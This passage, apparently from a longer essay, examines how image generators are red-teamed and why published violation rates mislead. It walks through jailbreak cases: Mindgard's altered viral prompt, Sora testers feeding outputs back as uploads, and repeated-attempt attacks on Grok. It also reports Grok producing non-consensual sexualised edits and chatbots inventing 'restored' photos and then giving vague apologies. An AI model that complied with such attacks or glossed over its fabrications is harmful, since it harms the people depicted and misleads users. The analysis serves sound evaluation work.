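Some outputs become harmful only after they leave the system. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives the example of a video of a protest, which is fine in a film but becomes disinformation when someone presents it as a real event. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's risks, tests and safeguards.) OpenAI concluded that trying to prevent every problem of this kind was neither practical nor advisable.

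### How the test cases multiply

Imagine a team planning tests for an image editor. It lists five types of image (photograph, video still, screenshot, drawing and scanned document), six subjects (the user, another private adult, a public figure, a child, a crowd and a religious object) and eight requests, such as restoring the picture, changing the clothes or animating the scene. If the user makes T requests in a row, the number of test cases is:

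cases = 5 × 6 × 8ᵀ

This gives 240 cases for one request, 1,920 for two and 15,360 for three. If the user can upload two pictures and their order matters, the total for three requests rises to 460,800.

Running each of the 15,360 cases separately would take 46,080 generations, about three times as many as OpenAI's outside testers made with its video generator, Sora, between September and December 2024. Users make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models, according to a company figure reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*, so they will reach many combinations that no tester tried.

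The team can drop combinations that make no sense, such as changing the clothes in a scanned invoice. It can also use a method from software testing to choose 48 of the 240 single-request cases so that every pair of features occurs at least once. But the abusive bikini edit combines three features: a photograph, a private adult and a request to change the clothes. The 48 cases have about a one in five chance of including any particular combination of three.

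Sequences of requests matter because people edit pictures in steps. In a demonstration of ChatGPT's image tools, OpenAI combined uploaded pictures of two men and a dog in a photo of a children's party, added screaming children, redrew one of the men as a cartoon, dressed everyone in company sweaters and finally removed the men. None of these requests is worrying, but a safety check has to track which figures still represent real people after the user has changed their clothes, surroundings and style.

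Adding consent to the test plan as a feature with two values doubles the number of listed cases but produces no new inputs, because the system receives the same picture and the same words whether or not the person pictured has consented. The two cases call for opposite responses, but more testing won't help the system tell them apart without outside information. The developer has to obtain that information, refuse both requests, or accept that some of the edits it allows will be abusive.

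### What testers found in answers about pictures

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could analyse images, was one of the first widely available systems of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes three groups who tried it before its general release in September 2023. Outside experts, 25 of whom OpenAI thanks by name, looked for risks. More than a thousand early users worked with the model over three months. Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for people with impaired sight, began a pilot in March with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers and had 16,000 by September.

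Two of the experts' findings are case 3 harms because judging them depends on specialised knowledge. Testers with medical training noticed that the model could confuse left and right in a scan. Doctors read a scan as though the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image shows the left side of the body. Most people wouldn't notice the error in the model's answer, and a mistake about which side of the body is affected can be very dangerous. In another test, the model correctly gave the historical meaning of the Templar cross but didn't mention that hate groups in the United States now use it.

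In case 3, testers also showed the model the flags of several states and asked which state to move to. The model favoured whichever flag came first. Each answer looked reasonable on its own, and the testers discovered the problem only by changing the order and asking again.

Other problems were easier to see. When testers asked an early version of the model to advise the woman in a picture, it talked about her body weight, although nobody had mentioned weight. As in case 2, a reader can object to this reply without having a category for it. OpenAI calls the broader problem "ungrounded inferences", conclusions about a person or place that neither the picture nor the text supports. It trained the model to refuse such requests, using examples that testers had collected, and the refusal rate on its internal test reached 100%.

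The blind testers found harms that an attacker would probably not have looked for. One complained that the model had very confidently described a menu item that wasn't there. The tester couldn't check the menu and had to trust the model. Be My Eyes warned people not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. Red-teaming exercises that concentrate on attacks tend to miss such errors. Weidinger and colleagues' comparison showed that users often flag conversations about image analysis and software, which testers rarely try.

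The same testers also objected to one of the safeguards. They wanted descriptions of the people they met and of their own photographs, which a sighted person gets by looking. OpenAI, worried about privacy and bias, let the tool describe faces without naming anyone. Its model refused requests to identify people more than 98% of the time. This was a reasonable compromise, but a red team made up only of people trying to misuse face recognition would have had little reason to report how the refusals disadvantaged blind users.

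OpenAI also tested requests in which the text and the picture are each harmless alone but harmful together. It made these by taking existing harmful text requests and replacing some of the words with pictures. After further training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. The method belongs to case 1 because it checks whether a picture can elicit a known harm, and it can't reveal a harm that has no equivalent in text.

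People have since found uses that the 2023 tests did not describe. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI reports that some users upload child sexual abuse material and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail. Asking for a description of an image is ordinary, and it was one of the most common requests in GPT-4V's early trials. Testers who varied only the wording of requests would therefore not find this problem.

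### What testers found in edits, images and video

OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red team DALL·E 2 in February 2022, according to an article preserved by the AI Incident Database. One early lesson was that a safeguard can cause harm. When OpenAI tried to filter out sexual content, the model produced fewer pictures of women in general, which people could notice only by looking at multiple pictures.

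OpenAI then learned from a larger group of users, adjusting its filters after they had made 3 million images (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). It later changed how the system handled prompts that described people without specifying race or gender. OpenAI says in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that users were then 12 times more likely to report that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

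Uploads played a larger part in the testing of Sora. From September to December 2024, while OpenAI was still developing the safeguards, testers in nine countries made more than 15,000 generations. They used public images and AI-generated ones, and tried Sora's tools for extending, blending and altering videos. Earlier that year, other testers had tried a version without the finished product's safeguards.

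Testers found that harmless uploads could become prohibited sexual, violent or deceptive videos, and OpenAI strengthened its filters as a result. They also used the most worrying output from one attempt as the starting picture for the next, which produced material that no single prompt could. Chatbot testers can also build on earlier replies, but here the system's own output returns as an upload, and a filter that checks each request separately may detect only a slight change to the picture.

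By March 2025, ChatGPT could edit pictures itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) identifies three abilities that brought new risks: transforming uploaded images, making pictures that look like photographs, and following detailed instructions, including for text and diagrams. Outside testers from OpenAI's network and from Scale AI, a data company, tested areas OpenAI had prioritized. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It also used a program to generate thousands more, some with uploaded images.

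OpenAI used broad rules to deal with some of the facts a picture can't show. At launch, it barred edits of realistic photographs of children, whatever the request. Even this rule depends on a classifier that guesses a person's age. In tests, the classifier recognised 97% of realistic images of children, but it labelled only 78% of realistic images of adults as adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some adults could not edit photographs of themselves.

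OpenAI began with a stricter rule about consent for Sora 2. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company restricted uploads of images showing realistic people, did not allow video uploads at launch, and blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed to the use of their likeness through a dedicated feature. This feature gave OpenAI the missing information about consent, but only for people who had signed up.

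OpenAI later relaxed the rule. *Creating with Sora safely* says users could upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented. This requirement may discourage some people, but an abuser can lie. Testers can lie too, which would show whether any other safeguard catches the abuse, but they can't measure how often real users lie. OpenAI ended the product on April 26, 2026, as it notes in *Launching Sora responsibly*.

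OpenAI's tests of AI-generated diagrams are the clearest recent example of testing that led to a new risk rule. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the company asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. Biological harm was already a known category, but OpenAI needed a specialist to establish that pictures could contribute to it. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and found that a few were accurate enough to be of possible help. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company responded by writing an image-specific version of its biological safety policy and applying it to everything users upload or generate.

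The cards also contain the following results:

| System | Source of the prompts | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | Outside testers' conversations | 97.1% of outputs did not violate policy |
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | Text prompts modelled on real use | 93.2% of outputs did not violate policy |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Targeted red teaming | Safeguards blocked between 95.1% (violence and gore) and 99.7% (self-harm) of unsafe videos |
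| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | 3,112 prompts written to cause violations | Safeguards caught 96.1% of unsafe images, leaving 99.1% of all outputs safe |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | A fixed set of prompts written to cause violations | 1.09% or 1.41% of prompts led to an unsafe image that the user would see, depending on the model |

These percentages have different denominators. For Images 2.0, the safeguards missed 27 unsafe images, which is 3.9% of the 685 unsafe images and 0.9% of all 3,112 images in the test.

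The second row is odd because the system did worse on prompts resembling ordinary use than on those from people trying to break it. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The prompts meant to resemble ordinary use were also text only, so they didn't test the system's ability to use uploaded pictures, one of the three abilities that OpenAI had identified as a source of new risks.

A similar gap remains in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). The system now analyses the uploaded picture and the prompt together to detect malicious edits, which is sensible because some harms can't be detected from either one alone. But OpenAI reports "image-based requests" only within a category called "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire, jailbreak attempts, and fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. The unsafe rate for the whole category was 1.64% for one model and 1.53%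 for the other, so readers can't tell how often the system made abusive edits to uploaded photographs. OpenAI has since published a card for Images 2.6, listed in its *Deployment safety* index.

The older GPT-4V and Sora cards describe what outside testers tried and what surprised them. The newer cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 consist mostly of automated results on prompts that OpenAI wrote to violate its policies, and the only outside tester they mention is the bioweapons expert. OpenAI may still run open-ended exercises without reporting them. The automated tests are better for comparing versions, and the company says it now focuses more on judging the real risk of harm than on matching outputs to a taxonomy. However, readers learn much less about unexpected findings from the newer cards.

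### Sexualised edits of real people

Around January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to sexualise photographs of real people without their consent. In mid-January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

Reuters tested Grok in two batches of prompts. In the second, which it ran five days after first asking the company for comment, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. The rate was lower than in the first batch, but Reuters could not tell whether this was due to a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. X and xAI did not answer its questions about what they had changed.

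Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused, typically with a warning about non-consensual content. Their developers had evidently listed this harm and built defences against it. This made it a case 1 harm for the industry, and anyone planning tests for Grok could have copied the category from a competitor. More imaginative red teaming would probably have made little difference, because Grok complied most of the time with a kind of request that was already known.

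The boundaries of the category were less settled. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce them. Reuters notes that such images could fall under the Take It Down Act, a US law against abusive AI-generated images. A judge looking only for nudity would have passed all 29 pictures. If a team's rule covers only nudity, humiliating a real person who is still partly dressed is an unmapped harm. It is case 2 if a human judge knows that the person had not agreed, since the judge would still recognise the harm, and case 3 if the judge does not know.

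The European Union has since added a related category of harm to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. A ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of people from ordinary photographs, began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The National Law Review reported in July that it was part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act. Lawmakers, like red teams, added the category after people had already been harmed.

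A legal category obliges developers to look for the harm, but a suggestion in a research paper does not. Testers still need a rule for judging individual pictures, because the images from Grok show that the word "nudification" alone is not enough.

### The ChatGPT images of June 2026

In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures. Mindgard had slightly changed a popular prompt that people were sharing for funny results, according to Capital FM's report on the story, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) reports that the pictures included sexual violence and crime scenes. The researchers warned that people could use the flaw to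 make sexual deepfakes of real people.

OpenAI said it had added more safeguards against that type of prompt after "investigating this trend". The researchers replied that small changes could still make the system produce disturbing pictures, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026).

This was case 1. OpenAI's tests had covered sexual and violent images for years, and its card for Images 2.0, published less than two months earlier, included both. Nobody had expected such a harmless-looking prompt to produce them. RISE and other automated searches look for this kind of trigger. Mindgard, however, started from a joke the public had already spread, which suggests testers could usefully spend some time modifying whatever is popular with users that week.

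When people asked ChatGPT and Gemini to restore an old photograph but didn't attach one, both chatbots invented a picture, often an unsettling one, as Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* describes. When users questioned them about the pictures, the chatbots gave generic apologies.

The imaginary test plan for an image editor would have missed this, because it included a request to restore a picture and five types of image, but no option for a missing image. Adding that option would raise the number of single-request cases only from 240 to 248, since a missing image has no subject to vary. Running more tests from the original plan would not have helped, because the planners had not thought to include that option.

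The restored photographs are harder to classify than Mindgard's pictures. If the result showed graphic violence, it was another case 1 harm. If it was only creepy, no ordinary safety rule would cover it, but a person would notice the problem, as in case 2. A user who believes that the upload worked may also accept an invented face as a restored one. If the invented picture showed a smiling grandmother, a judge who saw only the output would find nothing wrong. Detecting this failure requires checking that there was an original, so it is a case 3 harm, although it is easy to test for once somebody has thought of it.

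Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that in July Mindgard got violent images from Grok similar to those from ChatGPT. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Testers who try a prompt only a few times may therefore get a different result from those who persist. The company behind Grok, by then called SpaceXAI, did not respond to a request for comment.

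### Images that testers may not create

Mindgard did not pursue its Grok findings as far as it could have. Peter Garraghan of Mindgard told Axios that more testing would probably turn up "worse stuff that will trigger police at your door". An exploratory tester does not know what the next picture will show, and creating or keeping it may in some cases be illegal.

OpenAI explained in September 2025 that US law bans creating or possessing child sexual abuse material, which makes it illegal to red team a model with it, even if the material is simulated. Developers therefore cannot fully test the safeguards meant to stop a model from producing such material.

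Developers can test some parts of a system separately. OpenAI checked Sora's age classifier on nearly 5,000 harmless pictures of real and fictional children and adults. The classifier correctly identified 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children, or 98%. Another test measured how well Sora's filters blocked nudity and suggestive content. Good results on both tests are encouraging, but they don't show how the complete system behaves when someone tries to make it produce sexual images of children. OpenAI says it runs several evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but its published results for Images 2.5 don't include a separate rate for sexual images of children.

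Outsiders also know little about the detectors. Fewer than five classifiers for previously unknown abuse images are commercially available, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety*. Their makers face legal obstacles to evaluating them because the data is illegal to possess, and they have little commercial reason to publish detailed results. In November 2026, OpenAI released a detection tool, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, and its index of safety documents now lists a model card for an image classifier of this kind. More documents like this would help, although outsiders still couldn't repeat the tests.

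US developers want more legal protection for this work. OpenAI supports a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would protect responsible reporting, cooperation and measures to detect and reduce harmful AI-generated content. A state law would presumably leave the federal ban in place. In November 2025, the UK government proposed a more direct solution, an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce abuse material.

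Authorised testing of this kind makes sense for case 1, because the authorities can name the harm, choose the testers and set rules for storing and destroying the results. It helps less with open-ended exploration. An independent tester who is investigating harmless photo edits and unexpectedly gets an illegal picture may have no authorisation, and could not have known they needed it. Organisers should therefore decide in advance which subjects nobody may upload or request, when a tester must stop, and whom to contact without copying the picture. They should also record where testing stopped for legal reasons, so that nobody later mistakes an untested area for one where testers found no violations.

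## What a violation rate measures

OpenAI has published two failure rates for ChatGPT Images 2.0. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), 0.87% of the images in an April test broke OpenAI's rules and got past every safeguard. When OpenAI retested the product in September as a baseline for the next version, the rate was 1.64%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either version's system card. The product may have become less safe, but OpenAI may also have changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted failures, and any of these changes can double a rate even when the product stays the same.

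### Above and below the line

In April, OpenAI ran its prompts in an ordinary mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before generating an image. A grading model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus.

| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
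| Rule-breaking images that the safeguards missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In thinking mode, the safeguards missed more than three times the share of unsafe images. But they had far fewer to catch, because OpenAI had trained this mode to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. Users would have seen about the same proportion of unsafe images in either mode. Someone checking the safeguards needs the third row of the table, and someone worried about what reaches users needs the fourth.

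The 6,944 images also come from only 3,112 prompts. The first run in thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. Repeating the prompts measures the safeguards more precisely but does not increase coverage.

The numerator of a violation rate depends on what counts as a violation. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test by the data company Scale AI in which a reply counted if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. When the company's graders assess a single finding, they also consider what the user asked for. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. A plain rate counts each of these as one violation, so a system with nine critical failures scores better than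 one with ten medium failures on the same test.

### What the number estimates

A violation rate of 3% describes the outputs that somebody judged. People usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it, such as which of two systems is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when attack success rates support such a conclusion.

In an example medical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who calls the new treatment better is making a claim about future patients, and is also assuming that three-year survival matters more than side effects or cost. Similarly, someone who calls one AI system safer than another is making a claim about cases beyond those tested, and is also judging which outcomes matter most.

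Behind each rate, then, is a quantity that the team can't observe directly. To define it, Chouldechova and colleagues ask for three things:

1. Success criteria (s), which state exactly which outputs count as harmful, as an ideal expert would decide.
2. A distribution of goals (D), which gives the harmful requests of interest and how often each one comes up.
3. Conditions (C), which cover what the attacker knows, what the attacker may do and which version of the system is under attack.

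The quantity is the probability of success for a goal drawn from that distribution:

α = P(s = 1), for a goal drawn from D and attacked under C

A real test uses a judge in place of the ideal expert and a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution.

Two rates are comparable if they have conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities they estimate are worth comparing. For example, two-year survival on one treatment is not worth comparing with three-year survival on another, however many patients take part. Measurement validity means that each rate is a good estimate of its quantity.

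Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If developers train a new version on the benchmark's prompts, the benchmark no longer measures what it did before. A comparison can also be valid when the procedures differ. A team testing for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition for the whole country but different prompts in English and French.

Teams doing open-ended red teaming can't set success criteria at the start, because they can't write a rule for a harm nobody has thought of. A success rate based on the scores that Ganguli and colleagues' testers gave themselves would average over 324 personal definitions of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to open-ended red teaming, since its purpose is to find examples, which doesn't require a rate. Oathout and colleagues advise teams to agree on what counts as a violation before they test. An exploratory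 team can do this only by exploring first, then writing the rule and measuring with new prompts.

### How many tries make one success

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. The older method got one reply to each harmful request. The new method got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings for how the model chooses its words), and a scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge.

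If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

The study compared the chance of success in one try with the chance of at least one success in hundreds of tries. If a single try has only a 1% chance of success, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

To find out how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the tests on two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They used the same 100 requests and 49 settings but drew 49 replies for each combination, so they could calculate both kinds of rate from the same replies. On the larger model, the single-try rate stayed at around 20% under almost every setting, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings made the replies more random.

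More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average. But a 3% chance of success per try becomes a 78% chance of at least one success in 49 tries, so the small increases had a large effect on the rate of success within 49 tries. The original study was partly right about the settings, because the smaller model's single-try rate did rise more clearly with randomness.

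Repeating a plain harmful request can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. A survey of 17 jailbreak methods found that 31% of plain requests succeeded against the smaller Llama model in one try, while the best method reached 88% with about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, with the model set to give very random outputs, and 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the comparison is rough, but the number of tries probably accounts for much of the gap between 31% and 88%.

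An average over single tries also hides which attacks work. In Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, the team ran each of 384 attacks 50 times. Many hardly ever worked, and a separate group worked much more often. (GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

Suppose two sets of attacks both have a single-try success rate of 10%. In the first set, every attack works a tenth of the time. In the second, a tenth of the attacks always work and the rest never do. After ten tries per attack, about 65% of the first set will have succeeded at least once, but only 10% of the second.

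A single-try rate is useful for studying users who come across a harmful output by accident, while the rate over many tries is more relevant to a patient attacker. Either can be the right one to publish, as long as the developer also publishes K, the number of tries.

### The mix of prompts

Imagine an image generator that fails on 0.1% of prompts about violence and 20% of prompts about real people. A team has 10,000 prompts to divide between the two areas:

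| Prompts about violence | Prompts about real people | Expected violations | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 100 | 9.9 + 20 = 29.9 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5 + 1,000 = 1,005 | 10.05% |

The overall rate rises more than thirtyfold, although the model is the same. Each rate is correct for its own mix of prompts, but neither matches what users experience unless they send prompts in those proportions. A team can arrive at the first mix without trying to make its product look good, because prompts about violence are easy to write and prompts about real people raise legal problems.

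Publishing the rate for each area solves part of the problem. But a higher rate for hate speech than for adult content may mean that the system is weaker on hate speech, or that the hate speech prompts are harder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing scores on a novice's exam in one subject with scores on a graduate's exam in another. They consider the comparison reasonable if both sets of prompts come from real use, since it then shows which kind of harmful request the system complies with more often in practice.

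Some prompts don't belong in the test because answering them wouldn't violate a policy. The survey of 17 methods used 160 prompts that were supposed to seek violations of AI companies' policies, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time and found that one clearly sought a violation, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could do something. The survey had reported success rates of over 80% in this area for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated them as a failure to enforce the policy, but many of the "successes" may have been appropriate answers to legitimate questions.

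An area with few prompts has little effect on the violation rate, and an area with no prompts has none. Advice, which users often flagged, made up at most 1.3% of any red-teaming collection that Weidinger and colleagues compared. Even if a chatbot responded to half of the advice prompts with harmful advice, this would add at most 0.65 percentage points to a rate calculated from one of those collections.

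The mix also depends on the testers' instructions, which can change a success rate, as Feffer and colleagues found.

### Errors by the judge

Everything so far assumes that the judge is right. If p is the true violation rate, the rate that the team observes is:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. With a true rate of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the judge correctly flags 0.45% of all outputs and wrongly flags 1.99%, so the observed rate is about 2.4%. Most of the flagged outputs are harmless, and the observed rate is almost five times the true rate.

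The judge's errors can also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the observed rates are 60% and 46%. The judge catches 90% of the first system's violations and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless replies, while for the second system it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. A team that checks only overall accuracy would not notice this difference.

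Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

False alarms appear to be common in automated attacks. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies from four open models that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They considered only 1,437 of the replies (22%) harmful by the paper's counts, although its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. The team then tried four other judges on a balanced selection, and on average they did only slightly better than chance.

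These judges would probably do better than this in ordinary use, because another judge had already flagged every reply in the selection as harmful. But attacks that rely on many tries create the same difficulty. One of the tested attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough to record a success. The study can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed, because no person labelled the replies it had judged harmless.

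When harms are unmapped, the harmful outputs that a judge misses are the main concern. Suppose that 3% of a system's outputs are harmful, 1% in listed categories and 2% in a category that nobody has thought of. The judge catches 90% of the listed harms, wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, and treats the unlisted harms as harmless. The observed violation rate is then about 1%, made up of 0.9% from listed harms and 0.1% from false flags. In a test of 1,000 outputs, the team can expect about ten flags and 20 missed unlisted harms, and in a test of a million, about 10,000 flags and 20,000 missed unlisted harms. The larger test estimates the observed rate more precisely, but that rate is still about two percentage points below the true rate of 3%.

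Real classifiers can perform poorly on harms they were not trained to detect. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety classifier that the security company Sangfor runs in front of its customers' chatbots. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The classifier scored 86 on a general safety benchmark but only 22 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, a category missing from its training. On the same material, Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 0.88 out of 100, and the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma scored zero. After Sangfor named the category and trained its classifier on it, the classifier's score rose to 99.

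Ming and colleagues acknowledge that language explains part of the gap, because the test mixed Chinese and English and both outside classifiers centre on English. The category also presumably reflects Chinese rules, which Meta and Google may never have meant their classifiers to enforce. Even so, a team that used one of these classifiers as its judge would have reported a violation rate near zero whatever the chatbot said on the subject.

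Sangfor's results for gambling show that a better classifier can lower the observed violation rate even when the share of harmful requests stays the same. Before retraining, the classifier caught 43% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. Afterwards, the figures were 99% and 1.5%. If a tenth of the requests are harmful in both cases, the formula gives an observed rate of 20% before retraining and 11% after. A manager who saw only those two rates might wrongly conclude that users were making fewer harmful requests.

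Correcting for the judge's errors by working the formula backwards requires an estimate of the judge's sensitivity, and therefore labelled examples of the harm, which don't exist for an unmapped category. A general language model may be a better judge than a narrow classifier, since Petri's judges identified behaviour that nobody had listed, but its sensitivity to the next unlisted harm is unknown. It may also assign that harm to the most similar known category. The total would then be right, but the rates by category would mislead whoever had to fix the problem.

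In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of text and images for this situation by randomly deleting categories from the list it received. They rewarded it for recognizing that an example fitted none of the remaining categories and for suggesting a suitable name. They report improvements of 52.6% in detecting unlisted risks and 64.8% in describing them. The method is a promising way to raise sensitivity above zero, but somebody had already named every harm in the tests, and a category deleted for one training example could still appear on the list for another.

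### One image generator, three rates

In March 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generation with three sets of prompts. The chat model could refuse a request before generating an image, and filters could block the prompt or the finished image.

| Source of the prompts | Unsafe with filters only | Unsafe with filters and refusals | Acceptable requests refused by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
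| Outside testers' conversations | 4.5% | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Conversations written by a program | 3.1% | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Text prompts modelled on real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.7% |

The first and last columns of figures suggest why the full system did worse on the prompts modelled on real use than on the testers' attacks. The chat model's refusals removed about a third of the unsafe results from the testers' conversations but hardly any from the realistic prompts. The system also refused many acceptable requests in the first two sets and almost none in the third. The realistic prompts probably looked innocent, so the chat model let nearly all of them through, including some that led to forbidden pictures. If so, many of these prompts worked like the implicitly adversarial ones in the Adversarial Nibbler contest.

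The third set may also have contained a larger share of difficult subjects, or the automatic grader may have made different errors on it. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts the set contained or how they were divided between categories, so outsiders can't check either explanation. OpenAI drew the prompts from across its safety categories, presumably leaving out ordinary requests such as birthday cards, so the 6.8% figure doesn't mean that one in 15 pictures made by ordinary users was unsafe.

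The first two sets gave similar results, which made OpenAI more confident that its policies worked consistently. That confidence is reasonable for attacks on those policies. But the program wrote its conversations from the same policies that the grader applied, so the similar results are weak evidence about harms the policies don't cover.

The 1.09% rate that OpenAI published in September 2026 for one of its ChatGPT Images 2.5 models has a similar scope. It comes from a fixed set of prompts written to produce violations in nine categories: sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse, wrongdoing, and "Other". The rate was 0.52% for sexual content and 2.86% for wrongdoing, so more wrongdoing prompts would have raised the total. OpenAI warns that the figures don't show how often such prompts arise in real use, and that the automatic labels may contain errors.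 An image harmful in a way OpenAI's policy doesn't cover would count as safe.

### Tracking one system under one protocol

A developer with an imperfect judge and an arbitrary set of prompts can still use violation rates to learn whether a new version fails more often than the old one, provided that the imperfections stay the same. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy will likewise show whether its owner is losing weight.

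The details OpenAI published about its September test show that the falling violation rate proves little. OpenAI ran the old product and two new models on the same prompts and compared the results prompt by prompt, using a statistical test that counts only the prompts on which two versions differed. The share of unsafe images that would have reached users fell from 1.64% to 1.09% for one model and 1.41% for the other, but OpenAI states that neither drop was statistically significant. For extremism, the rate fell from 2.56% to zero, but those percentages could come from as few as 39 prompts, in which case the whole drop was one image.

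Other developers publish less. The only safety result in Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) is that performance was "broadly consistent with the prior model version". Microsoft gives no violation rate, number of prompts or description of the judge, so nobody outside the company can check how good the comparison was.

A shared protocol can also distinguish between systems if the gap is large enough. Oathout and colleagues gave six models the same 1,849 human-written prompts, covering eight kinds of cyberattack skill and 20 ways of persuading a model to help. The worst model produced violations on 44% of them, and the two best on under 1%. Judge error alone is unlikely to explain that gap, because the judge would have to flag over 40% of the worst model's harmless replies and almost none of the two best models'. The same results are much weaker evidence about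 which of the two best models is safer. Every prompt was a single message, although Scale AI itself warns that attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

For a change in the rate to reflect a change in the system, several conditions have to hold:

- The team uses the same prompts each time, or draws new ones from the same source in the same way.
- Developers don't train the system on those prompts or on close copies. The model that Samvelyan and colleagues retrained in this way refused almost every similar prompt but still often failed against a new search.
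- The number of tries, the settings and the active safeguards stay fixed.
- The judge stays fixed too, and people check its errors on each version's outputs, because a new model may write or draw in a style that the judge misreads.
- The team also tracks how often the system refuses acceptable requests. A system that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero.

Finding a new harm makes these conditions harder to meet. If a team adds a category to its rules, the rate will probably rise, even if the system has been producing that harm for years. If the team leaves the category out to keep the series comparable, the rate will still omit a known harm. The practical solution is to keep the old series and start a second one under the new rules. A team that has stored its earlier outputs can judge them again under those rules to see how often the harm occurred before the category existed, at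 least on the prompts it tried.

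## What a low violation rate can and cannot show

A developer that publishes a low violation rate usually wants readers to conclude that the system will rarely cause harm. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Testers found few violations.
2. They tried enough inputs, enough times.
3. Their trials resemble real use, including use by people who want the system to misbehave.
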